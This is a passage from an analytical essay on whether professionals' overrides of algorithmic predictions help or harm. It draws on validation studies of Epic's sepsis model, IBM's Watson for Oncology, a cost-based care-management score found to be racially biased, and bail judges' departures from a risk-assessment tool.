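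An expert catches fewer of an AI's errors when she tends to make the same ones. If a patient's chart wrongly says that he has no allergies, a model and a doctor who both rely on it can recommend the same dangerous drug. Suppose that half of an algorithm's errors come from faults like this, which the expert never catches, and that she catches half of the others. Her s falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With f still at 0.1, the break-even point drops from about 83% accuracy to about 71%, and above that point her overrides do more harm than good.

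Shared errors are likely when a model has learned from experts' past decisions, because it can pick up their mistakes along with their knowledge. These errors may also become a larger share of the total as a system improves, because developers can most easily fix the errors that users notice and report. If so, s falls as e falls, and both changes make an expert's overrides less likely to help. A second reviewer with the same training and chart would add little, but someone who examines the patient or phones the family is more likely to have information that the model lacks.

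The calculation also assumes that e measures errors in what matters. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" to describe how the choice of metric determines which method comes out best. He argues that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the metric leaves out. If so, some of their apparent mistakes may be good decisions.

The effect on an audit can be very large. Suppose a tool predicts rearrest with 99% accuracy in a place where arrest records match people's actual behaviour only 80% of the time, and the records' mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. The expert from the earlier example catches half of the tool's errors about actual behaviour and overrides a tenth of its correct outputs. The tool is right about actual behaviour about 79% of the time, and her overrides raise that to about 82%. Measured against the arrest records, however, the same overrides cut accuracy from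 99% to about 82%. An auditor who had only the records would wrongly conclude that she was making the decisions much less accurate.

Professionals could use this argument to excuse any bad record by saying they were pursuing a goal that nobody had measured. Meehl's answer to clinicians who felt surer about a particular case was to count how often they were right when they felt that way. An employer can likewise check how often a professional's overrides serve the goal they claim. The Virginia officer feared that a homeless heroin user would die if released, and her agency could test that prediction by recording overdose deaths among similar defendants in jail and after release.

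## Validation studies of the Epic sepsis model

Hospital records usually show which patients later developed sepsis, so researchers can check a sepsis model's alerts against what happened. They have repeatedly tested the model in Epic Systems' electronic records software. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. These tests suggest that staff had good reason to distrust the first version, which Epic released in 2018. The second version, from 2022, is much more accurate, but most of its alerts are still false.

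### How the first version worked

Because sepsis can damage a patient's organs, doctors try to start treatment early. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But early sepsis is easy to mistake for other conditions. According to Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians*, patients could meet the criteria of an older screening checklist just because they were pregnant or in labour.

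No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers identify cases from a combination of entries in patients' medical records. Most of the recent studies use a definition called Sepsis-3. A patient counts as a case if staff order cultures (tests for microbes in blood or another body fluid) and antibiotics, and a score of organ function worsens by at least two points at around the same time. This definition therefore excludes any patient whom nobody suspected of having an infection.

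The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a penalised logistic regression. This kind of model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk score. The penalty keeps the weights small, so the model is less likely to fit quirks of its training data. Epic developed the model using records of about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. The model gave every patient a new score between 0 and 100 several times an hour, and Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8. The inputs included laboratory results, demographic details and medication data such as antibiotic orders.

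### The 2021 test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

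Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so about 12% of its alerts were correct.

Wong and colleagues also checked whether the patients with sepsis had received antibiotics in time, meaning before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. Of the 843 patients the model caught, 183 had not. They made up 7% of all sepsis cases. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that 60% of the patients the model missed still got antibiotics in time. Together these figures give a rough comparison of the model and the staff:

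| Sepsis cases at Michigan | Antibiotics in time | Antibiotics late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Model generated an alert | 660 | 183 |
| Model generated no alert | about 1,030 | about 680 |

The staff gave timely antibiotics in about two-thirds of sepsis cases, while the model flagged one-third. Only about one alert in 38 concerned a patient who had sepsis and whose antibiotics were late, so a doctor who ignored every alert would have missed little. Some patients may have been on antibiotics for another reason, which would make the staff look better at recognizing sepsis than they were. About 860 patients with sepsis got antibiotics late or not at all, so the staff had plenty of room to improve, but the model identified few of these patients.

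Epic disputed the findings. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company as saying that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. Epic said doctors and ward nurses would use a higher threshold and get fewer false alarms. It also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

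The point about thresholds is fair for the number of alerts, but the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold and would still have been 0.63. A higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of the cases.

The two sides also used different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, told Michigan Medicine that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis during a stay without showing when it began. If the start time is unknown, researchers can't tell whether a high score predicted sepsis or came after doctors had diagnosed it.

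### Predicting what doctors already suspected

When doctors suspect sepsis, they order blood cultures, antibiotics and a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood of many patients with sepsis. They don't wait for the patient to meet the formal criteria. With the first Epic model, an antibiotic order could raise the patient's score, so the doctor might then get an alert about a patient she was already treating.

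Researchers call this label leakage. Information about the answer gets into the model's inputs, so the model appears to predict something that somebody already knows. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the first version's accuracy came from scores produced after doctors had begun to act. The study used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In about 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers calculated the model's accuracy several times, leaving out more of the later scores each time.

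| Scores included | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% |
| Only those before an order for blood cultures | 0.53 | 6% |
| Only those before any sign of testing or treatment | 0.47 | 5% |

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports the first three AUROCs as 87%, 62% and 53%. The paper's headline AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, comes from a stricter test that excluded all scores after the first order for cultures, lactate, antibiotics or fluids. In that test, the model's positive predictive value was 5%, about the same as the share of all hospitalisations that involved sepsis, so an alert gave staff almost no information.

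Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because less data is available early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they excluded predictions made after the first order. Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, as one would expect if it depended more on doctors' suspicions.

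Leakage also makes override records harder to interpret. A doctor who closes an alert because she has already ordered antibiotics may appear to have dismissed a correct alert.

Studies elsewhere found that alerts often came too late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments that used the model's first version. Among patients with both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after the onset of sepsis, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) reports on another emergency department study, which found that the model made no difference to how quickly patients with sepsis got antibiotics. The median antibiotic order came five minutes before the score reached 6. Only 21 patients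 in that study had confirmed sepsis.

In a randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, emergency patients whose doctors received the model's alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Epic's director of nursing said they got antibiotics almost an hour sooner, in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. The trial was small, with about 600 patients, but random assignment makes it stronger evidence of an effect than the studies that only measured accuracy.

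The alerts at MetroHealth went to pharmacists as well as doctors, which may be part of the explanation. Antibiotics can take hours to reach a patient even after a doctor suspects sepsis. A pharmacist who gets an alert can get them there sooner, even if the doctor already suspects sepsis, so a model that is no use for diagnosis may still speed up treatment.

### The second version

The second version combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Its inputs still include medication, so label leakage remains possible.

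Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 study, also led a much larger test of the new model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four American health systems. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | AUROC before clinicians recognised sepsis | Positive predictive value per encounter | Positive predictive value per score, over four hours |
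|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 2% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 2% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 4% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 2% |

The third column is the most important change from the first version. Wong and colleagues took the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures as the point when clinicians recognised sepsis. When they counted only the scores before that point, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. When the model was right, its median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians recognised the sepsis, depending on the site. The first version did worse on the same patients, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%.

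These results have some weaknesses. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. The exclusions removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. The alerts were also live during the study. An alert could have led a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, the patient might have been counted as a sepsis case as a result of the alert. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because the rate of sepsis at each site stayed close to its earlier level.

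Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by running the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, without showing clinicians the scores. Across 198,494 encounters the AUROC was 0.89. It didn't fall when the researchers counted only scores before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those before the first lactate order. Doctors often order lactate first, so the model's scores may still partly reflect their suspicions.

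Easy cases also accounted for much of the 0.89 AUROC. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and fewer than 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.75 among patients whom the emergency department admitted to hospital, the group doctors are most likely to want help with.

Accuracy also varied from hospital to hospital. The second version did worst at Michigan and Oregon, the two systems whose data came only from large referral hospitals with very sick patients. The first version also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A nurse in a referral hospital may therefore have more reason to doubt the alerts than one using the same model in a community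 hospital.

### Counting patients and counting scores

The last two columns of the table describe the same model at the same threshold, but one gives a positive predictive value of 13% to 26% and the other 2% to 4% because they define a correct alert differently.

Suppose a patient develops sepsis 60 hours after arriving, and her score has been above the threshold since hour 10. A per-encounter evaluation counts this as one correct alert. But the model produces a score every 15 minutes, so she had 200 high scores in those 50 hours. If a high score is correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, 16 of the 200 (8%) are correct. The model identified the right patient, but its scores were little help in predicting when she would need treatment.

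Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared evaluation per hospitalisation with evaluation per score, using 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts. The second version of the model had an AUROC of 0.86 per hospitalisation but only 0.62 per score. There were about 6 false alerts for every true one per hospitalisation and about 24 per score.

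The per-hospitalisation method makes the model look more accurate than it is in several ways. For a patient who develops sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, but most of those stays are short, which gives the model few chances to raise a false alarm. At Tufts, the median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for patients with it.

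The figure of 0.62 may understate the model's accuracy at other hospitals. Tufts hadn't retrained the model on its own patients. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, which left out any accuracy the model gained by giving higher scores early in a stay, when most sepsis begins. At Mass General Brigham, which had retrained the model, the AUROC per score over eight hours was 0.84.

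The accuracy that staff experience depends on how the hospital delivers the alerts. If a high score puts a patient on a watch list once, the per-encounter figure is a reasonable guide. If an alert pops up whenever the score is high, nurses will experience accuracy closer to the per-score figure. Many hospitals therefore mute repeat alerts for a few hours. When the Tufts researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC per score fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced the alerts that would have come just before patients developed sepsis.

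### Evidence on deaths

A preprint from May 2026, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, examines deaths, which Wong and colleagues didn't design their study to measure. It compares inpatients at one health system in the 15 months before clinicians could see Epic's scores with those in the four months after. In the later period, 1.21% of patients died. A statistical model that the researchers trained on data from the earlier period predicted 1.82%.

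Before-and-after comparisons like this can't separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of anything else that changed. The earlier period included a whole winter, while the later one ran from late August to 26 December. Encounters fell from about 195 a day to about 111, which suggests that the two groups of patients may have differed. The statistical model adjusts only for differences captured in its data.

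The size of the effect, a third fewer deaths than predicted, is also hard to believe. Kamran and colleagues note that sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. If that was true at this health system, and the alerts worked only by improving sepsis care, they would have had to prevent nearly all deaths involving sepsis. Antibiotic use also fell, although sepsis alerts are usually meant to get antibiotics to patients sooner. Fewer needless prescriptions could explain the drop, but so could a healthier group of patients.

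An earlier before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues (2023) linked the first version of the model to 44% lower odds of death from sepsis. Dutta and colleagues point out that the study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and that a hospital running a sepsis campaign may detect more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if care doesn't improve.

### What staff did with the alerts

None of these validation studies shows that clinicians ignored alerts they should have followed. The 2021 study excluded hospitalisations in which staff could have received a live alert, so the doctors treating the 183 patients had no alerts to override.

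Few records of how staff responded to the alerts are public. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024) reports that the Epic model sent more than 140,000 alerts at Yale New Haven Health in the first ten months of 2023, and that staff acknowledged 13% of them. AgileMD sells a competing product, so it had an interest in publicising that figure. Vizient (2024) reports that staff at another hospital cancelled 50% to 85% of sepsis alerts, but doesn't name the model that produced them. Neither source shows how many of the unacknowledged or cancelled alerts were correct, or whether the patients were already getting treatment.

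If the alerts at Yale were about as accurate as those at Michigan in 2021, ignoring most of them was a sensible use of limited attention. EHRIntelligence's *EHR Sepsis Alert Volume Raises Clinician Burden Concerns* reports that during COVID-19, sepsis alerts rose by 43% at hospitals using the Epic model, even though the number of patients fell.

The same habit could lead to avoidable deaths with the second version. Suppose it sends 1,000 alerts, one per patient, and 200 of those patients have sepsis. In the 2026 study, about 10% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. At that rate, 20 of the 200 would die. If acting on the alerts brought treatment forward by three hours, and each hour reduced deaths by 4%, two or three of those 20 would survive, but not if staff ignored all the alerts. This is probably an overestimate, because doctors wouldn't treat every patient at once and the 4% figure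 may partly reflect how ill the patients were. For the first version in Houston, where the median warning time was zero, the same calculation gives almost no deaths from ignoring the alerts.

Staff would still be wrong to give antibiotics to all 1,000 patients, since 800 of them don't have sepsis. A quick bedside check is much less burdensome than treatment and could find many of the 200 who do, but a nurse who closes alerts unread will skip it.

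Hospitals could check whether staff still dismiss alerts out of a habit formed with the first version. All four health systems in the 2026 study had used that version for their alerts, then switched to the better second version without changing anything else about how the alerts worked. If staff dismissed correct alerts about untreated patients as often after the switch as before, the habit probably survived. Wong and colleagues didn't report how staff responded, so it is unknown whether the habit leads to deaths.

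Distrust is still justified at many hospitals. Epic told the researchers that in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were running the second. A nurse who changes hospitals could get an alert from either version without knowing which.

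## Other clinical models that staff distrusted

Epic offers hospitals many prediction tools besides the sepsis model, and outside researchers have tested several of them. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), mainly from the New York hospital group Northwell Health, combined 22 outside studies of Epic's tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The studies cover more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The results suggest that the first sepsis model was worse than most of Epic's tools, though others also fell short of the company's figures.

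| Epic model | What it predicts | AUROC in outside tests | AUROC reported by Epic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICU Mortality | Death in intensive care patients | 0.89 (one study) | 0.90 |
| Emergency to Inpatient | Admission from the emergency department | 0.84 (one study) | none |
| Deterioration Index | Transfer to intensive care, or death | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | Death within about a year | 0.76 | 0.89 |
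| Unplanned Readmission | Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Sepsis Model, first version | Sepsis | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Patient No-Show | Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The intensive care, deterioration and readmission models had AUROCs within 0.03 of Epic's figures, while the other three models that could be compared fell short by more than 0.1. The mix of patients may explain part of the gap. The end-of-life index had an AUROC of 0.82 among 215,731 older adults, but only 0.73 and 0.71 in two small groups of cancer patients, who are harder to rank by risk because so many are seriously ill.

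A nurse also can't learn much from a model's average performance about how well it works at her own hospital. The sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network, and the deterioration index ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals at Yale New Haven. Even a model that performs as advertised can frustrate staff. At Yale New Haven, a threshold that caught half of the patients who deteriorated had a positive predictive value of 6%. A higher threshold raised that to 14% but caught only a quarter of those patients.

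TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports Epic's response that most of the studies tested first-generation models. The company pointed to the 2026 validation of its newer sepsis model, which did much better. This is a fair defence of what Epic sells now, but the clinicians who distrusted the older tools were using the versions that these studies tested.

A model can also perform worse in validation than its vendor reported and still help patients. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes such a tool, used for children at two emergency departments. After the hospitals introduced it, children with sepsis got their first intravenous fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. The time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance. The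 study compared care before and after the tool's introduction, and the alert prompted staff to meet in a "sepsis huddle", so the improvement may have come more from the meeting than from the score.

### Watson for Oncology

Doctors complained about IBM's Watson for Oncology, software that recommended treatments for individual cancer patients, before there was public evidence of its problems. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) reports that IBM said the software covered 13 cancers, was used by 230 hospitals and drew on data from real patients for its recommendations.

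Internal IBM documents, however, blamed IBM's engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York for training Watson on a few hypothetical cases instead of real patient data, as Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds* recounts. Watson learned from a few specialists' treatment recommendations, not from evidence of which treatments worked best across a large set of cases. So an oncologist elsewhere who disagreed with Watson was largely disagreeing with those specialists' opinions about invented patients.

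The documents were slide decks that a senior IBM health executive presented in the summer of 2017. The medical news site STAT obtained them and published its report in July 2018. *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, from KFF Health News, quotes that report. IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" while the company was promoting the product around the world. One doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida told IBM executives in crude terms that the product was worthless. The doctor said the hospital had bought it for marketing and in the hope that IBM would eventually achieve its vision, according to The Daily Beast. This resembles the decoupling that Christin found in newsrooms and courts.

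IBM replied that the documents were out of date, and HealthExec dates the incidents in them to 2016. For about two years, then, an outsider would have seen doctors resisting a product whose maker said it had learned from real patients, and could easily have attributed their complaints to professional pride.

The documents don't establish how often Watson was wrong, because they give examples of bad recommendations but not the total number of recommendations. Morris (2018) notes in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* that no patients were harmed. Perhaps oncologists caught the dangerous recommendations, which would make this a clear success for buffering. Or they may have used Watson too little for its mistakes to matter.

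Oncologists could easily notice this kind of fault. They already knew how they would treat the patient, so they could spot a dangerous suggestion in a single case.

### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Doctors did much less to correct a fault that showed up only when researchers compared thousands of patients. Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use a commercial score to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such score at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

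The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the next year's medical costs. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th, it gave the primary care doctor information from the patient's records and asked whether the patient would benefit from enrolling.

The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

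These two findings are compatible because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, an algorithm that predicts spending accurately will reproduce the gap by giving a higher score to whichever of two equally sick patients is likely to get more care.

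Cost was therefore a proxy outcome, an easily measured substitute for what the programme is meant to address. To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data to predict different outcomes, then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
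|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital would choose the first of these models if it tested them against cost, and the third if it tested them against illness. If a doctor overrode the score to enrol a sicker patient who would cost less, her decision would count as a mistake in a test against cost. Some insurers' predictions of how long a patient will need to stay in a care facility could have the same weakness, because past stays partly reflect what insurers agreed to pay for.

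The doctors could make such corrections because they made the final choice for many patients. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who entered the programme with groups of the same size selected by simulation.

| How patients were chosen | Black patients in the group | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
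| Predicted sickest among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Predicted sickest overall, ignoring the original score | 29.2% | 7.6% |

If the doctors had chosen the sickest patients at each level of the score, the Black share would have risen from 18.3% to 26.9%. They achieved about a tenth of that increase, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The last column shows that the patients who enrolled had no more chronic illness than a random selection of patients with similar scores.

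The doctors may not deserve all the blame, because eligibility rules also affected who could enrol, and a doctor might reasonably have preferred a patient who seemed likely to benefit over one who had more diagnoses. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on professionals to correct a biased score. A doctor looking at one Black patient's chart couldn't tell that White patients with the same score tended to be healthier. She also got no prompt to consider patients below the 55th percentile. If doctors' own treatment of Black patients contributed to the lower spending, her judgment may even have contained the same error as the score.

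Changing what the algorithm predicted worked much better. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### When ignoring an alert may cost lives

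The strongest hint that distrust can be deadly comes from TREWS, the sepsis system in which prompt confirmation of alerts was associated with faster antibiotics. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that patients were 18.7% less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The figure comes from a 2022 study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. TREWS had flagged all of them before they received antibiotics, so staff could have learned something new from the alerts. After adjustment for how sick the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation, or about one fewer death for every 30 patients.

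The researchers didn't randomise which alerts clinicians confirmed promptly. Freethink gives the example of an overwhelmed care team, which might be slow to confirm an alert and also give worse care in general. Roy Adams, a co-author of the study, told Freethink that the researchers had tried to control for as many such factors as possible, but hospital records don't capture everything about how a ward is coping.

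The size of the difference is another reason for caution. Dutta and colleagues cite a figure of 4% per hour of delay, so getting antibiotics nearly two hours sooner would explain a difference of only about 8%. Fluids and closer monitoring could account for some of the rest, but so could differences between the patients or the teams treating them. A late confirmation also isn't necessarily a sign of distrust, since the clinician may already have been treating the patient.

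A trial can avoid much of this problem by randomising who gets the warning system. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, reports on a randomised study of CONCERN in nearly 60,000 patients at two health systems. With CONCERN, the risk of death was 35.6% lower and hospital stays were 11.2% shorter. The effects are large for a warning system, and the researchers who ran the study also developed the model. If the results hold up elsewhere, staff who ignored its warnings would be giving up a substantial benefit.

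CONCERN produces an hourly green, yellow or red score, based largely on how nurses document their observation of patients, including their notes. A nurse's worry about a patient is often private information, but the model uses traces of it in these records. A doctor who dismissed a red score might therefore be dismissing the nurses' judgment as well as the algorithm's output.

At UC Davis, the oncology nurse Melissa Beebe distrusted a sepsis alert but didn't feel free to ignore it. She believed that the algorithm hadn't taken her patient's leukaemia into account, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Her objection is plausible because leukaemia disrupts the white blood cell count, which doctors use as a sign of infection. But leukaemia also makes serious infections more likely, so a nurse who dismissed every sepsis alert for these patients could do great harm. The patient's test came back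 negative, which supports Beebe's judgment in this case but not a general rule of ignoring such alerts.

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy required staff to assess each one, which took nurses away from patients they already knew were at high risk. The sepsis models have higher false-alarm rates, but Mitchell's complaint suggests that even fairly accurate alerts may not be worth the interruption.

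Bad models can make staff distrust good ones. Albert Wu, who also co-wrote the TREWS study, told the AMA that most earlier systems had been wrong much more often than right, and that the false alarms undermined confidence. Beebe said in the Manila Bulletin that so many false alarms made it hard to tell when an alert was accurate.

### Which mistakes become known

Watson became a scandal because STAT obtained internal documents. Researchers were able to find the bias in the care-management score because they had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and data on the patients' later health, which companies rarely let outsiders see together. Both products were faulty, so reporters and researchers had something to expose.

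A good model that staff wrongly ignore leaves much less evidence. If a nurse dismisses a correct alert and the patient dies of sepsis, the death looks like any other death from sepsis unless somebody checks the alert log. Managers may switch the model off because few people use it, and then nobody will learn what it could have done.

Famous cases can give a badly distorted impression of how often clinicians are right to distrust a model. If clinicians distrusted 50 good models and 50 bad ones, they would be right half the time. But if the public heard about 20 of the bad models and only two of the good ones, clinicians would seem to have been right in 20 cases out of 22.

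Academic studies may have the opposite slant. Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, which would make Epic's tools look better than they are. Their review also left out studies that focused on what happened after hospitals acted on a model's predictions, so it can show how well the tools ranked patients, but not how many benefited or would have benefited if staff had paid more attention.

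Hospitals could find some of the missing cases before staff start using a model. Patel and colleagues recommend first running it silently, producing scores that staff don't see. If nurses also recorded which patients worried them during that period, the hospital could count the patients who deteriorated after only the model had flagged them. Staff would put such patients at risk by ignoring the model.

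## Overrides measured against outcomes in bail, hiring and child protection

A court can't find out whether the people it detains would have offended if released, whereas a hospital usually finds out which patients developed sepsis, including those whose alerts a nurse dismissed. Researchers call the court's difficulty the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have an observed outcome, or "label". Employers have the same problem with applicants they reject. Child protection agencies have a milder version of it, since a family they decide not to investigate may still come to their attention later.

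Suppose a judge and an algorithm consider the same 100 defendants, and each would release 80 of them.

| | Judge releases | Judge detains |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm would release | 70 people, 9 of whom offend | 10 people, outcome unknown |
| Algorithm would detain | 10 people, 4 of whom offend | 10 people, outcome unknown |

Of the 80 people the judge releases, 13 offend, or about 16%. The algorithm would have released 70 of the same people, 9 of whom offend, plus 10 whom the judge detained. Its rate could be much lower than the judge's (11% if none of those 10 would have offended) or much higher (24% if all of them would have). The judge may have detained them for a good reason that the algorithm didn't know about, so it isn't safe to assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar scores.

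### Comparing judges with an algorithm at the same release rate

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, previous arrests and pending charges, and it recommended release in about 84% of cases. The judges could override it for any reason. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

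The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended. So they can't easily defend an override by saying that they had another goal.

The method relies on judges taking turns on shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned a judge more or less by chance, and each judge sees a similar mix of defendants.

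They first estimated what the misconduct rate would be if the court released everyone below a certain risk score. If a judge had released nearly all of those people, they could use the misconduct rate among them. Where no judge was that lenient, the economists plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing.

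They then repeated the estimate for other cut-offs. A low cut-off releases few people and a high one releases many, so this gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate across the range of release rates the judges used.

Finally, they compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, to avoid penalising her just for being lenient. If she releases 95% of defendants and ranks them by risk exactly as the algorithm does, her misconduct rate will equal the algorithm's at 95%. Her rate can be lower only if she chooses better which 5% to detain.

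About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants. The economists estimate that following the algorithm without changing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year.

The comparison with a lottery is the most striking result but the least certain. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the 83% of defendants who were released, higher than the 14.7% estimated if all defendants had been released. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, so the judges were jailing the safer people. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true rate were two standard errors higher, at 16.7%, about 21% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct,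 and the judges would on average have done better than a lottery.

The evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is stronger. Without any extrapolation, the share of judges who did worse could have been from 0% to 98%, depending on assumptions about the detained defendants. When the economists extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and made cautious assumptions about everyone else, the share was still at least 87%. The result was similar when they counted only new arrests, counted only missed court dates, or weighted each offence by its cost to society.

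### What set the better judges apart

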